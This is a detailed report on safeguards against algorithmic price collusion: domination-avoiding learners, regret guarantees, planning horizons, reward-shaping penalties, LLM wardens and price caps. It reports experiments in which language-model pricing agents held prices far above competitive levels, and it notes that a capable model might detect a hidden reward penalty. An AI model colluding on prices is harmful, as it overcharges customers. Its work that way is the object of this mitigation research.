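Nisan and Zerah ran two older learning algorithms in the standard duopoly, with 15 permitted prices and a million periods. Both algorithms settled at the Nash price. The researchers then looked for the property responsible and proved that a large family of algorithms, which they call domination-avoiding, cannot keep prices high in this market.

The definition compares prices in pairs. Take two prices, $p$ and $p'$, and look back over every period so far. Given what the rival charged in a period, each of the two would have earned a certain profit. The price $p'$ dominates $p$ at level $d$ if $p$ would have done at least as well as $p'$ in no more than a share $d$ of the $t$ periods:

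$$\#\{s \le t : \pi_s(p) \ge \pi_s(p')\} \le d\,t$$

A domination-avoiding agent almost never charges a dominated price in the long run. More exactly, for any tolerance, say 1 percent of periods, there must be some positive $d$ such that, once the agent has run for long enough, it charges prices dominated at level $d$ in at most that share of periods. This must hold whatever the rival does.

Suppose $d$ is 1 percent and a shop has traded for 1,000 days. If a price of 1.70 would have earned more than 1.90 on at least 990 of those days, the agent should by now almost never charge 1.90. This is a weak requirement, because the agent only has to stop charging prices that have nearly always earned less than one particular alternative and doesn't have to find the best price.

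### Elimination on a grid of four prices

The consequences are much stronger than the definition suggests, because one agent's abandoned prices change what is worth charging for the other. A small version of the standard duopoly shows how. Let both firms choose from 1.30, 1.50, 1.70 and 1.90. The demand formula gives these profits per period for the firm whose price is in the left column:

| Own price | Rival charges 1.30 | Rival charges 1.50 | Rival charges 1.70 | Rival charges 1.90 |
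|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 0.146 | 0.199 | 0.238 | 0.261 |
| 1.50 | 0.149 | 0.234 | 0.316 | 0.374 |
| 1.70 | 0.112 | 0.198 | 0.304 | 0.400 |
| 1.90 | 0.071 | 0.136 | 0.231 | 0.337 |

1. A price of 1.70 earns more than 1.90 in every column, so both agents stop charging 1.90. For the same reason they stop charging 1.30, since 1.50 always earns more.
2. The price 1.70 survives for now. It earns less than 1.50 in three columns, but more when the rival charges 1.90 (0.400 against 0.374).
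3. Once both agents have given up 1.90, that last column stops occurring. In the columns that remain, 1.50 always earns more than 1.70, so 1.70 goes as well.

The only price left is 1.50, the closest on the grid to the Nash price of 1.473. Each firm would earn 0.337 instead of 0.234 if both stayed at 1.90. But each agent compares only its own possible prices, given what the rival charged, so it never compares those two outcomes.

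Nisan and Zerah prove this in two parts. First, in any game with finitely many players and actions, if all players use domination-avoiding agents, the share of time they spend on actions that repeated elimination removes falls to zero. Second, in the duopoly, elimination removes every price more than $2g$ away from the Nash price, where $g$ is the largest gap between neighbouring prices on the grid.

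The proof of the second part works down from the top of the price grid. The rival can't be charging more than the highest remaining price, and undercutting is least attractive when the rival charges exactly that price. If that price is far enough above Nash, charging one step less is more profitable even then, so the highest price is eliminated and the argument repeats one step lower. The same reasoning eliminates low prices from the bottom up. In the 2020 experiments, the gaps between prices were about 0.04, so domination-avoiding agents on that grid would end up charging no more than about 1.55, a price index of 0.17.

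The theorem gives no time frame for this. If the rival charged 1.90 in the first 100 periods and never again, 1.70 would have beaten 1.50 in those periods. Those 100 periods don't fall to 1 percent of the history until period 10,000.

### Which algorithms qualify

Multiplicative weights, one of the two algorithms in the simulations, is simple enough to write out:

1. Every permitted price starts with a weight of 1.
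2. In each period, the agent picks a price at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights.
3. It then works out what every price would have earned against the rival's actual price, including the prices it did not charge.
4. It multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta\pi}$, where $\pi$ is that price's profit and $\eta$ the learning rate.

The simulations used a learning rate of 0.005. If the rival always charged 1.90, charging 1.70 would earn the agent 0.063 more profit per period than charging 1.90. After 10,000 periods, or 27 years of daily pricing, the agent would be about 23 times as likely to charge 1.70 as 1.90. With a learning rate of 0.5, it would reach that ratio in 100 periods, but it would also react more strongly to random swings in demand.

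| Algorithm | How it chooses | Domination-avoiding? |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Charges the best price against the whole record of the rival's past prices | Yes |
| Multiplicative weights | See the steps above | Yes |
| Follow the perturbed leader | Adds random noise to each price's total past profit and charges the highest | Yes |
| EXP3 | Resembles multiplicative weights, but estimates profits only from prices it charged | Yes |
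| Internal-regret minimisers | Make sure that no consistent switch from one price to another would have paid | Yes |
| External-regret minimisers in general | Do at least as well as the best single fixed price | Not always |
| Q-learning with weight on the future | Charges the price with the highest estimated long-run value | No |

Some of the proofs assume that the firm knows in advance how long the algorithm will run. Firms rarely know this, but they can keep the guarantee by restarting the algorithm, making each run twice as long as the last. With multiplicative weights, they can instead lower the learning rate gradually.

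The agent may also have a memory. A firm could run one copy of a qualifying algorithm for summer and another for winter, or one for each pair of prices in the previous period. Nisan and Zerah prove that the combined agent still qualifies as long as the number of situations is finite. But the combined agent learns more slowly, because each copy learns only when its situation comes up.

### Two kinds of regret

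Suppliers may describe a pricing algorithm as "no-regret", which sounds like a promise of good behaviour. Regret is the extra profit a seller would have earned by pricing differently against the same rival prices. External regret compares the seller's record with the best single price it could have charged throughout. Internal regret looks at each price the seller charged and asks what it would have earned by consistently replacing that price with another one. (The calibrated regret that some economists propose for audits uses the same idea.)

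Nisan and Zerah show that sellers with no external regret can charge any price above the Nash level. In their example, two firms have no production costs, customers always buy from one of them, and the Nash price is 2. If both agents charge 3 in ten periods out of eleven and 30 in the eleventh, each earns an average of 2.73 per period.

No single price does better against this rival. At the best high price, about 26.75, the firm captures most of the market in the eleventh period but sells almost nothing in the other ten, so it earns an average of 2.34. At the best low price, about 2.70, it earns 1.66. External regret is therefore zero, although both firms always charge more than the Nash price.

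Internal regret reveals the problem. In the periods when an agent charged 30, it earned 15, and it would have earned 25.75 by charging 26.75 instead. In every other period, 26.75 would also have earned very slightly more than a price of 30. So 26.75 dominates 30, and a domination-avoiding agent with both prices on its grid would stop charging 30.

The result proves that some external-regret minimisers can reach such a pattern, but not that common ones do. In the simulations, both multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader went to the Nash price. A firm should still ask its supplier which kind of regret the algorithm minimises, because the guarantee applies only to internal regret.

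### How far ahead the agent looks

Memory alone does not disqualify an agent, and Nisan and Zerah attribute Q-learning's failure to meet the definition to the weight it puts on future profit. The four-price grid shows why. Suppose two Q-learners both charge 1.90, and each has learned that a cut to 1.70 leads to a lasting price war at 1.50. With a weight of 0.95 on the next period, staying at 1.90 is worth $0.337/0.05 = 6.74$, while cutting the price is worth $0.400 + 0.95 \times 0.234/0.05 = 4.85$. Each Q-learner therefore stays at 1.90, even though 1.70 would have earned more in every period so far. A domination-avoiding agent would compare the one-period profits, 0.337 and 0.400, and stop charging 1.90.

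The choice of time horizon therefore directly affects prices. In the standard duopoly, firms need to place a weight of about 40 percent on the next period to hold the monopoly price, but only about 10 percent to hold a price of 1.60. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) prove, in a simpler model with linear demand, that holding a higher price requires more patience from both sellers. An agent that looks only a little way ahead may still support a price somewhat above Nash. To exclude that, the firm has to set the weight at or very near zero.

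Keppo and colleagues also tested how the planning horizon affects pricing by language models in the standard duopoly. They told each agent in its prompt how much weight to put on future profit, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. The averages below come from ten runs per condition with a small open model from DeepSeek and five with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93.

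| Pair of agents | DeepSeek model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Both patient, but one cannot see the rival's prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |

The DeepSeek agents behaved almost as theory predicts. Two patient agents charged 22 percent more than the Nash price, two short-sighted agents charged the Nash price, and the mixed pair charged prices in between. In a typical mixed run, the short-sighted agent charged about 1.60 and the patient one 1.65. At those prices, the demand formula gives a profit of 0.298 for the short-sighted agent and 0.264 for the patient one, both above the Nash profit of 0.223.

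The horizon in the prompt clearly changed the GPT-5-mini agents' prices but didn't make them maximise current profit, so firms shouldn't treat a prompt as if it were the algorithm. Two short-sighted agents pushed prices almost down to cost, where each would earn only a tenth of the Nash profit. Either one could have more than tripled its current profit by charging about 1.33. The mixed pair ended near 2.00, above the monopoly price, although a seller that cared only about current profit would have answered 2.00 with about 1.68. Nisan and Zerah's guarantee covers algorithms that provably drop losing prices, and nobody has proved that a language model does this. A firm that wants the guarantee could use the language model to read market news and have one of the qualifying algorithms set the price.

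### Learning from untried prices

A short horizon doesn't help much if the agent never learns what a lower price would earn. Suppose a Q-learner that puts no weight on future profits tried a price of 1.70 only once, early on, when its rival charged 1.50, and earned 0.198. Later, both firms charge 1.90 and earn 0.337 each. The agent's table entry for 1.70 is still near 0.198, so it keeps charging 1.90, although cutting to 1.70 would now earn it 0.400.

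Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied pricing agents that gave no weight to future profit. Agents that learned only from the price they had charged could end up close to the monopoly price, while those that also worked out what the other prices would have earned priced competitively. This fits Banchio and Mantegazza's proof about spontaneous coupling.

In the simulations, the program can calculate these missing profits exactly because it has the demand formula. A real firm has to estimate them, usually by fitting a demand model to past sales, costs and rivals' prices and calculating the profit that each alternative price would have brought. If the model is wrong, the estimates will be too, and the agent may discard good prices or keep bad ones.

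EXP3 works without a demand model. It divides each profit it earns by the probability with which it chose that price, so profits from rarely tried prices count for more. On average, this corrects for the missing observations. The estimates are noisy, though, and the agent has to keep trying prices that look poor. A shop with thousands of sales a day may be able to tolerate this. A firm that sells a few expensive machines a month would wait years for a usable estimate and is better off with a demand model.

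### The shortcut of hiding rivals' prices

The language-model experiments give mixed support for hiding rivals' prices from the agent to prevent retaliation. When Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's past prices from one of two patient agents, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58 with the DeepSeek model. With GPT-5-mini it fell from 2.31 to 2.09, which was still above the monopoly price.

For agents that estimate demand, *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* shows how large the error from ignoring rivals can be. Suppose a firm's sales fall by $b$ for each unit it adds to its own price and rise by $c$ for each unit the rival adds. If the firm leaves out the rival's price when it fits a straight line to its sales, the slope it estimates is

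$$\hat{\beta} = -b + c\,\frac{\text{Cov}(p_1,p_2)}{\text{Var}(p_1)}$$

When the two prices move independently, the covariance is zero and the estimate is correct. When they move together one for one, with $b = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the firm estimates a slope of −0.5 instead of −1, so it underestimates its customers' price sensitivity by half. In the paper's duopoly with these values and no costs, such a firm charges the monopoly price of 1.00 rather than the Nash price of 0.67. These firms maximise only current profit, so a short horizon does not prevent this mistake.

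Prices can reach the monopoly level even when both firms start below the Nash price. Each finds that a higher price would earn more, so it raises its price. Because the two prices rise together, they become correlated, and the faulty estimates push them past the Nash price. The paper proves this for firms that start at the same average price and experiment very little. Firms that start between the Nash and monopoly prices keep their starting prices.

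The effect also appeared in a simulation of 801 representative rental homes in Boston, where monopoly rents were roughly a quarter above competitive rents. Rents ended above the competitive level for most starting points. When starting rents were 20 percent too low or too high, rents were above that level after five rounds of repricing.

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) finds that ignoring rivals does not reliably lead to high prices, which at first looks like the opposite conclusion. Its sellers also fit straight-line demand curves, but they keep adding small random changes to their prices. The resulting prices depend on how long they keep experimenting.

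If the random changes fade away, prices can end up almost anywhere. In one two-seller market with a Nash price of 1.56 and a joint-profit price of 2.08, three runs with identical settings ended near the Nash price, near the joint-profit price, and in between. When both sellers experimented on the same schedule, most runs settled above the Nash price. If the random changes never fade, prices settle around the Nash price, because independent experiments break the correlation that distorts the estimates. Wu and Zeevi prove this only for experiments that are large relative to the error, but in their simulations prices also converged in all 18 markets that fell well short of this condition.

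The two papers therefore agree once one accounts for experimentation. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize*, firms experiment at the start and then stop, and Wu and Zeevi also find that prices can stay high in this case. They interpret such prices as a failure to learn rather than a form of cooperation.

In the two-seller market above, permanent random price changes with a standard deviation of 0.22 would cost each seller about 2 percent of its revenue. A seller that includes rivals' prices in its demand model can gradually shrink its price experiments and still learn the true demand. In Wu and Zeevi's model, such sellers reach the Nash price without the lasting cost, and they earn more than competitors that ignore rivals' prices.

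This gives a firm a commercial reason to show rivals' past prices to its agent. The informed sellers in this model choose each price to maximise only the next period's expected revenue. An agent with the same information and a long horizon could learn to retaliate, as the 2020 Q-learners did. Letting the agent use rivals' prices but shortening its horizon is safer than hiding the prices and leaving the horizon long.

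### What a short horizon costs

An agent that maximizes only today's profit makes poor decisions whenever today's price affects later business for reasons unrelated to rivals. It would sell a hotel's last room cheaply on Monday, even if a guest would pay more for it on Tuesday. It would also charge too much for a first order at an online shop where low introductory prices attract customers who come back.

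The firm can fix much of this by including future value in the agent's costs. In the Boston simulation, each landlord maximises $(p - \lambda)\,q$, where the shadow cost $\lambda$ is the value the landlord gives up by letting the home today. The agent still looks at one period at a time, but it no longer treats scarce stock as free. A shop could do the reverse for new customers by subtracting their expected later profit from the cost of the first sale.

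The shadow cost calculation has to leave out rivals' reactions. If the estimate of tomorrow's value assumes that a price cut today will start a price war, the shadow cost will discourage price cuts just as a long horizon would. The firm should also keep a record of the calculation. Suppose both firms in the standard duopoly have a shadow cost of 0.20 on top of the unit cost of 1. Their Nash price rises from 1.47 to about 1.65, and an auditor who didn't know about the shadow cost would report a price index of 0.39.

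This repair works only as well as the forecast it relies on. Airlines and hotels already forecast the value of an unsold seat or room, so they would lose little by using it. For a firm that competes mainly through long customer relationships, one number per sale may leave out too much, such as how a sudden price rise affects trust.

The guarantee also assumes that every seller uses a qualifying algorithm, a limitation that adjusting costs does not remove. On the four-price grid, the agent drops 1.70 only because its rival has stopped charging 1.90. If the rival is a stubborn manager or a Q-learner that stays at 1.90, a domination-avoiding agent will settle at 1.70 because that price earns the most. A rival that understands how the agent learns may even be able to exploit it.

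The proof for the standard duopoly also assumes two sellers with equal costs and product quality, in a market that doesn't change. With more sellers or unequal costs, repeated elimination still works, but nobody has shown that it always ends near the Nash price. After a lasting shift in demand, the agent may keep avoiding a price that has become profitable, because it judges prices on its whole history. A firm can restart the agent after such a shift, but the agent then has to learn again.

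## Penalties in the reward for retaliation and for high prices

Some firms cannot shorten their agent's horizon because today's price affects their later business. Others already run a Q-learner and don't want to replace it. Both can keep the algorithm and change the profit signal from which the agent learns, which is called reward shaping. The firm subtracts a penalty, which it never actually pays, from each period's profit before passing the figure to the agent, so the agent learns as though certain behaviour earned less than it does.

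### A penalty on retaliation

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, designed a penalty on retaliation for Q-learning agents, as part of a method they call CURB. In each period the agent learns from the shaped reward

$$\tilde{r} = r - \lambda\, d$$

where $r$ is the firm's profit, $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty, and $d$ a measure of how much the agent's price depends on whether its rival has just cut. Profits are divided by the monopoly profit, so a penalty of 0.14 equals 14 percent of what the firm would earn in a period at the monopoly price.

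The measure $d$ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the agent's prices after the rival cuts its price and their distribution at other times.

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{p}\big|\,P(p \mid \text{rival cut}) - P(p \mid \text{rival did not cut})\,\big|$$

The distance is 0 if the agent prices the same way after a cut as it does otherwise, and 1 if it never charges the same price in both cases. Suppose an agent charges a low price 80 percent of the time after a cut and 10 percent of the time otherwise, and a high price the remaining 20 percent and 90 percent of the time. Both differences are 0.7, so the distance, which is half their sum, is also 0.7. With a weight of 0.2, the penalty is 0.14 per period, and it applies even in periods when nobody cuts.

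The program estimates the distance from the last 500 periods:

1. It counts a rival's price as a cut if it lies below the median of recent prices.
2. It compares the prices the agent charged one period after a cut with those it charged one period after any other price.
3. It ignores the difference if the agent's average price was not lower after cuts, since that would not be retaliation.
4. It multiplies the distance by the weight and subtracts the result from profit. With several rivals, it uses the largest distance.

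### The weight that the theorem requires

For two firms, Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a large enough weight removes punishment. Their theorem covers outcomes where learning has come to rest and each agent's strategy, including any threat it contains, is a best response to the other's. Above a certain weight, the strategies in such an outcome contain no threats, so each agent prices the same way whether or not its rival has cut. The threshold is

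$$\lambda^* = \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\varepsilon^* - 2\alpha} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \varepsilon^* = \frac{(1-\delta)\,\Delta^*}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible profits in a period, $\delta$ is the weight on the next period, $\Delta^*$ is the discounted profit that a punishment takes from the firm that cut its price, and $\alpha$ is the error rate in classifying the rival's prices as cuts. The proof shows that any punishment strong enough to deter a cut produces a distance of at least $\varepsilon^*$.

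The experiments used weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, none of which meets the threshold. Since $\varepsilon^*$ cannot exceed 1, the threshold is at least the gap between the highest and lowest possible profits. On the usual grid of 15 prices, profits run from about 0.27 to 1.27 times the monopoly profit, so the weight must be at least 1. For a realistic threat, it must be higher. If a rival answers a cut from the monopoly price by charging the Nash price forever, $\varepsilon^*$ is about 0.34 and the threshold is about 2.9. With an error rate of one in ten, the threshold rises to about 7.

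The proof also assumes that an agent considers whether it would do better to replace its whole strategy with one that never retaliates, which would avoid the penalty. A Q-learner compares only the prices available in its current situation. In the theory, the penalty in a given period is the same for all of those prices, so it doesn't change which one looks best. In the program, the penalty depends on frequencies counted over 500 periods, which one new price barely changes.

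The simulations are therefore better evidence for CURB than the theorem is, but it is unclear why the penalty works in them. With a weight of 0.2, even the largest possible distance lowers an agent's reward by only 0.2 per period, while each firm gains 0.34 when both charge the monopoly price instead of the Nash price. An agent that compared the two would accept the penalty. One possible explanation is that a Q-learner updates only the cell it has just used, so the penalty lowers its estimates for the prices it is charging and leaves the others unchanged. The agent may then switch to other prices more often, in which case the penalty works partly by prolonging its search.

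### Simulated price cuts

Prices can stay high even without retaliation. Two agents that always charge 1.925, whatever the other does, have a distance of 0 and receive no penalty. Either agent would gain by cutting its price, but it can only discover this by trying a cut, and it may stop exploring before it does.

CURB therefore also feeds each agent invented experiences, a method Sivachandran and Paleja call belief injection. Every 100 periods, the program creates five fictitious records of price cuts for each agent. In each record, the agent charges a low price, its rival stays at a high one and doesn't retaliate, and the agent earns the profit given by the demand formula. The program then updates the agent's table as if the recorded events had happened. At a learning rate of 0.15, five updates to the same cell close a little over half the gap between the old estimate and the new value.

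The invented records give the agent the kind of information about untried prices that made agents competitive in the experiments of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. However, the records are all generated as if the rival won't respond. If the rival does retaliate, the agent's estimate is wrong, and its firm loses money until real experience corrects it.

### What CURB achieved

In the standard duopoly, Sivachandran and Paleja ran each condition 20 times for 3 million periods, with every agent using the same method. Without intervention, the agents charged about 1.82 and the profit index was 0.88. CURB with a weight of 0.2 lowered the index to about 0.003. One of the two agents ended at exactly the Nash price of 1.473 in all 20 runs, and the other averaged 1.475.

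The effect depended strongly on the weight. A weight of 0.05 changed almost nothing, 0.1 lowered the index partway, and 0.2 and 0.5 brought it close to zero.

Sivachandran and Paleja tested the two components separately at a weight of 0.2. The penalty alone only partly lowered the index, and the invented price cuts alone left it near its original level. If the agents just hadn't known that a cut would be profitable, the invented cuts should have helped on their own. Perhaps they didn't because real cuts kept provoking a response, which erased what the agents had learned from the invented ones. The test can't establish this, because five records per 100 periods may have been too few.

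A forced price cut gave more direct evidence of the penalty's effect. Without the penalty, the rival followed the cut, as in the 2020 experiments. After training with the penalty alone, at a weight of 0.5, the rival did not respond.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Three firms, 20 million periods | A weight of 0.2 lowers the index partly, 0.5 brings it near zero |
| Cournot competition, where firms choose quantities and the market sets the price | A weight of 0.5 brings the index to zero; hiding rivals' exact quantities lowers it only partly |
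| Deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network | All tested weights lower the index substantially |

In the Cournot market, where a firm undercuts a rival by producing more, the program counted any quantity above the median as a cut. The formal proof doesn't extend to three firms, so only simulation supports the three-firm result.

Three million periods is far too long for an agent to learn in a live market, so a firm would have to train it in a simulated one first. The training would be only as good as the simulation's demand model.

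### Retaliation and ordinary competition can look alike

The retaliation penalty's main weakness is that competing firms also respond to price cuts. In the standard duopoly, the most profitable response to a rival's price of 1.925 is 1.66, and the most profitable response to 1.473 is 1.473. An agent that always responded this way, one period later, would have the maximum distance of 1. Sivachandran and Paleja's point that Nash play is never penalised holds only for an agent that charges the Nash price in every period.

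Discouraging such responses can reduce the agent's profit. If a rival cuts its price to 1.66 and the agent stays at 1.925, the agent earns 0.201. Cutting to 1.55 would earn it about 0.304 and would also benefit customers. The distance does not depend on the size of the response, so an agent that always answers a cut by lowering its price one step of 0.04 scores the same as one that starts a price war.

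Changes in demand can also produce a penalty when nobody has retaliated. Suppose demand is weak at weekends, and the agent and its rival both charge less on Saturdays and Sundays without watching each other. The day after its rival charges the low price, the agent charges it too half the time, on Sunday but not on Monday. After the other five days, it charges the low price one time in five, on Saturday. The distance is 0.5 minus 0.2, or 0.3. A firm could fix this case by comparing only the same days of the week, but it would have to know about the pattern.

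The result also depends on what the firm counts as a cut. Sivachandran and Paleja offer several definitions besides the median rule:

- Any departure from the usual high price counts. The firm has to know that price, perhaps from a trial run without the penalty.
- A price counts if it could never earn more than the Nash profit, whatever the other firms charged. In the standard duopoly this would apply only below about 1.25, so no price on the usual grid would count as a cut.
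- A rival's price counts if the rival earned unusually more than its competitors in that period. A firm rarely knows its rivals' profits, and asking for them would create the legal risk that it is trying to avoid.

The median rule is probably the most practical choice because it needs only the rival's public prices. But if a rival hasn't changed its price in 500 periods, none of its prices lies below the median, and the program has nothing to compare. The penalty therefore doesn't apply in the markets that most need attention, where prices are both high and steady.

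### If high prices do not rest on retaliation

Sivachandran and Paleja designed CURB for high prices sustained by punishment, and they leave open whether its signal is informative when something else sustains them. Punishment may not always be the cause. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a Q-learner could have raised its profit by 17.5 percent on average by following the best plan of price changes, even against a rival that responds to price cuts. *Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning firms can sustain high prices with strategies that contain no punishment.

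*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* finds that, in 36 percent of simulations with a more advanced type of learning agent, the punishments agents learned made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a cut would have raised profit, but typically by only hundredths of a percent.

The penalty can change an agent's behaviour even if retaliation is not the cause of high prices, because it acts on any response to a price cut, and the Q-learners in these experiments do respond. Without that response, a cut that an agent happens to try looks better than before. But if no agent tries one, prices stay where they are, and lowering them depends mostly on the invented cuts. A firm that suspects failed learning should therefore start with better estimates of what untried prices would earn, and add the retaliation penalty only if its agent still responds to cuts in a way that current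 profit can't explain.

### A penalty on high prices

A penalty on the price level works whatever the cause of the high prices. Garra tested one on language-model agents, adapting Joseph Harrington's model of a cartel that faces damages if an authority detects it. The penalty grows with the size of the overcharge and with how long it has lasted. The program calculates it in five steps:

1. It computes the price index $z_t$ from the average of the two firms' prices.
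2. It sets a detection probability $\phi_t$, which is zero for the first 24 periods. After that, $\phi_t = 0.02 + 0.8\max(0, \bar{z}_t - 0.2) + 0.5\max(0, z_t - z_{t-1})$, up to a maximum of 1, where $\bar{z}_t$ is the average index over the last 25 periods.
3. It computes each firm's overcharge, $h_t = \max(0, p_t - p^N)\,q_t$.
4. It adds this to a running total that fades over time, $X_t = 0.9X_{t-1} + 0.15h_t$.
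5. It shows the agent a profit of $\pi_t - \phi_t X_t$ instead of $\pi_t$.

If prices stay constant, the running total settles at 1.5 times the overcharge. The table applies the formula to two firms that charge the same price for a long time, with quantities multiplied by 100.

| Common price | Price index | Actual profit | Penalty | Profit the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 22.3 |
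| 1.56 | 0.2 | 25.9 | 0.1 | 25.8 |
| 1.65 | 0.4 | 29.1 | 2.2 | 26.9 |
| 1.79 | 0.7 | 32.5 | 8.2 | 24.3 |
| 1.93 | 1 | 33.7 | 16.3 | 17.4 |

With the penalty, the monopoly price yields a lower reward than the Nash price, but a moderate overcharge still yields a higher one. Two agents that maximized their joint profit after the penalty would charge about 1.65, well above the Nash price.

DeepSeek-V3.1 agents ended up lower than that. Under the wording that had led to higher prices, the penalty reduced their average price from 1.73 to 1.51 and the price index from 0.569 to 0.080. The number of runs that ended above the Nash price fell from all seven to three. A written warning about antitrust monitoring, with profits left unchanged, lowered the index only to 0.242. Under the milder wording, prices were below the Nash price with or without the penalty.

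This evidence is promising but thin, because it comes from one model and seven runs per condition. The main significance tests compare prices under the two wordings and don't test whether the penalty lowered them. If the price had stayed at its average of 1.51, the formula would have deducted about 0.2 percent of profit. The actual penalty averaged 4.7 percent over the last 50 periods, so some runs must have had much higher or less stable prices. Garra chose the formula's constants by judgement and doesn't present them as the best ones.

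The agents still followed each other's prices. Between periods 101 and 300, a rise of 0.10 in a rival's price was associated with a rise of about 0.04 in the agent's next price, compared with about 0.02 without the penalty. Garra cautions against reading this as punishment, since the two agents may have been adjusting together around a lower price. The penalty acted on the price level rather than on the matching, the reverse of CURB.

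Nobody told the agents about the penalty, and a keyword search of their notes found no clear sign that they had detected it. A more capable model might, because it has its price, cost and sales data and can calculate that 36.5 units at a margin of 0.925 should earn 33.7, not the reported 17.4. To avoid this, a firm can openly label the adjusted figure as profit after a compliance charge, but no experiment has tested whether this would work as well as the hidden penalty.

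Garra designed the penalty for regulators, but a firm could use the formula on its own agent. The firm should then replace the average market price with its own price, because otherwise a rival's high price increases the penalty on the firm's agent. If the rival stayed at 1.925, the original formula would push the agent's price from its best response of 1.66 down to about 1.52, and the firm would lose about 6 percent of its actual profit.

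### Fines without a fixed rule

A similar idea barely worked in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper from a machine-learning conference. The agents ran on a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Another copy of the model acted as a "warden", which saw the firms' prices and profits and fined each firm. Over 20 runs with two firms, the profit index fell only from 0.442 to 0.393, well within the margin of error. With three firms, it rose from 0.154 to 0.308.

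Garra's penalty lowered the price index by 0.49, while the warden's fines in the two-firm market lowered it by about 0.06, from 0.43 to 0.37. The two studies measure the index differently, so average prices give a fairer comparison.

The gap probably depends more on how the penalty changes with the price than on the total taken from the agents. The total doesn't explain it, because the warden's fines averaged 4.2 percent of profit with two firms, close to the 4.7 percent in Garra's experiment. Garra's formula takes almost nothing near the Nash price and nearly half of profit at the monopoly price. Its average was low because the agents had moved away from the prices it penalizes most. A fine that took the same 4 percent of profit at every price would not change which price is most profitable.

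The warden was instructed to bring about low prices but also to fine the firms as little as possible, with minimal effect on their profits. These instructions made weak fines likely, yet two firms that move together from the Nash price to the monopoly price raise their profits by half. The warden also had no formula for setting fines, so an agent may have struggled to tell which price had caused a fine.

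The models differed too, and no experiment has tested both penalties on the same model. But results from another market also support fixed rules. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) report that sanctions under published rules, enforced from outside the firms, cut severe collusion from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent in a Cournot market. A firm that shapes its own agent's reward should likewise use a written formula and check that the penalty rises faster than the profit from a higher price.

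### Price and margin caps

A cap is simpler than a penalty. The firm removes every price above a limit from the agent's options, or the program that posts prices replaces any higher price with the limit. The cap works with any kind of agent, and unlike a penalty, it can't be outweighed by the extra profit from a higher price.

A loose cap reduces the profit from high prices less than it seems to. If the cap is 1.70, halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices, two firms that both charge it still earn 71 percent of the extra profit they would gain by moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price. To hold that share to 10 percent, the cap would have to be 1.50, less than 0.03 above the Nash price. Few firms can estimate the Nash price that precisely.

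A tight cap also becomes outdated quickly. If both firms' unit costs rise from 1 to 1.20, the Nash price rises to about 1.65, and a cap of 1.55 would hold the firm below the competitive price. Limiting the margin between price and cost avoids this problem, since a margin cap of 0.55 would then allow a price of 1.75. But a margin cap does not adjust to changes in demand. If $\mu$ rises from 0.25 to 0.35, the Nash margin becomes 0.61, which is above the cap.

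If competitors know the cap, it can become the price they all charge. *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (Knittel and Stango, 2003) examines American credit cards in the 1980s, when many states limited the interest rate that banks could charge. In a competitive market, a ceiling well above the going rate should have no effect. The working-paper version reports that well over half of card issuers facing a ceiling charged exactly that rate, and that a statistically significant share did so even though the ceiling was not binding. This was more likely in concentrated markets, less likely where the ceiling was high, and harder to sustain by the end of the decade, as the market became national.

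Those ceilings were public and applied to every issuer in a state. A firm's own cap is less dangerous as long as it stays private. Competitors that use the same supplier's default cap would be in much the same position as the banks.

A language model may also treat a stated limit as a target. In the position paper's experiments, the prompt mentioned a maximum price of 2.89, and agents with an ordinary business description charged 1.67 on average. When the researchers replaced the business terms with symbols such as X and Y, the agents charged 2.83, just below the maximum and far above the monopoly price. They did much the same with no competitor in the market, so the high prices came from poor reasoning, not coordination. The result is still a good reason to enforce the cap in the program that posts the price and leave it out of the prompt.

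A firm with many products can build its limits into the calculation of its best prices, which is called constrained optimisation. For a single product in the standard duopoly, the firm simply charges the unconstrained best price or the cap, whichever is lower. With many related products, the problem can be much harder. *Constrained Pricing in Choice-based Revenue Management* (2025) explains that programs often solve for the probability that a customer buys each product, then convert these probabilities into prices. Even simple price limits can make the problem non-convex when it is written in terms of probabilities, so a standard solver may stop at a solution that isn't the best one. The paper develops an approximation method for this problem. A firm should compare the constrained prices with the unconstrained ones, because some of the lost profit may come from the solver rather than the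 limit.

### What the firm has to know

| Safeguard | Demand | Unit cost | Competitive benchmark | Definition of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation penalty | No | Only to calculate profit | No | Yes |
| Invented price cuts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expected-damages penalty | Yes | Yes | Nash and monopoly prices | No |
| Price cap | To choose the limit | To choose and update the limit | Nash price | No |
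| Margin cap | To choose the limit | Yes, kept current | Nash margin | No |

The benchmark is the hardest part to get right. To calculate a Nash price, a firm needs to know its rivals' costs as well as its own. It should not obtain the rivals' costs from the rivals themselves, but it can estimate them from public information, such as input prices. It should then test the penalty across a range of plausible benchmarks.

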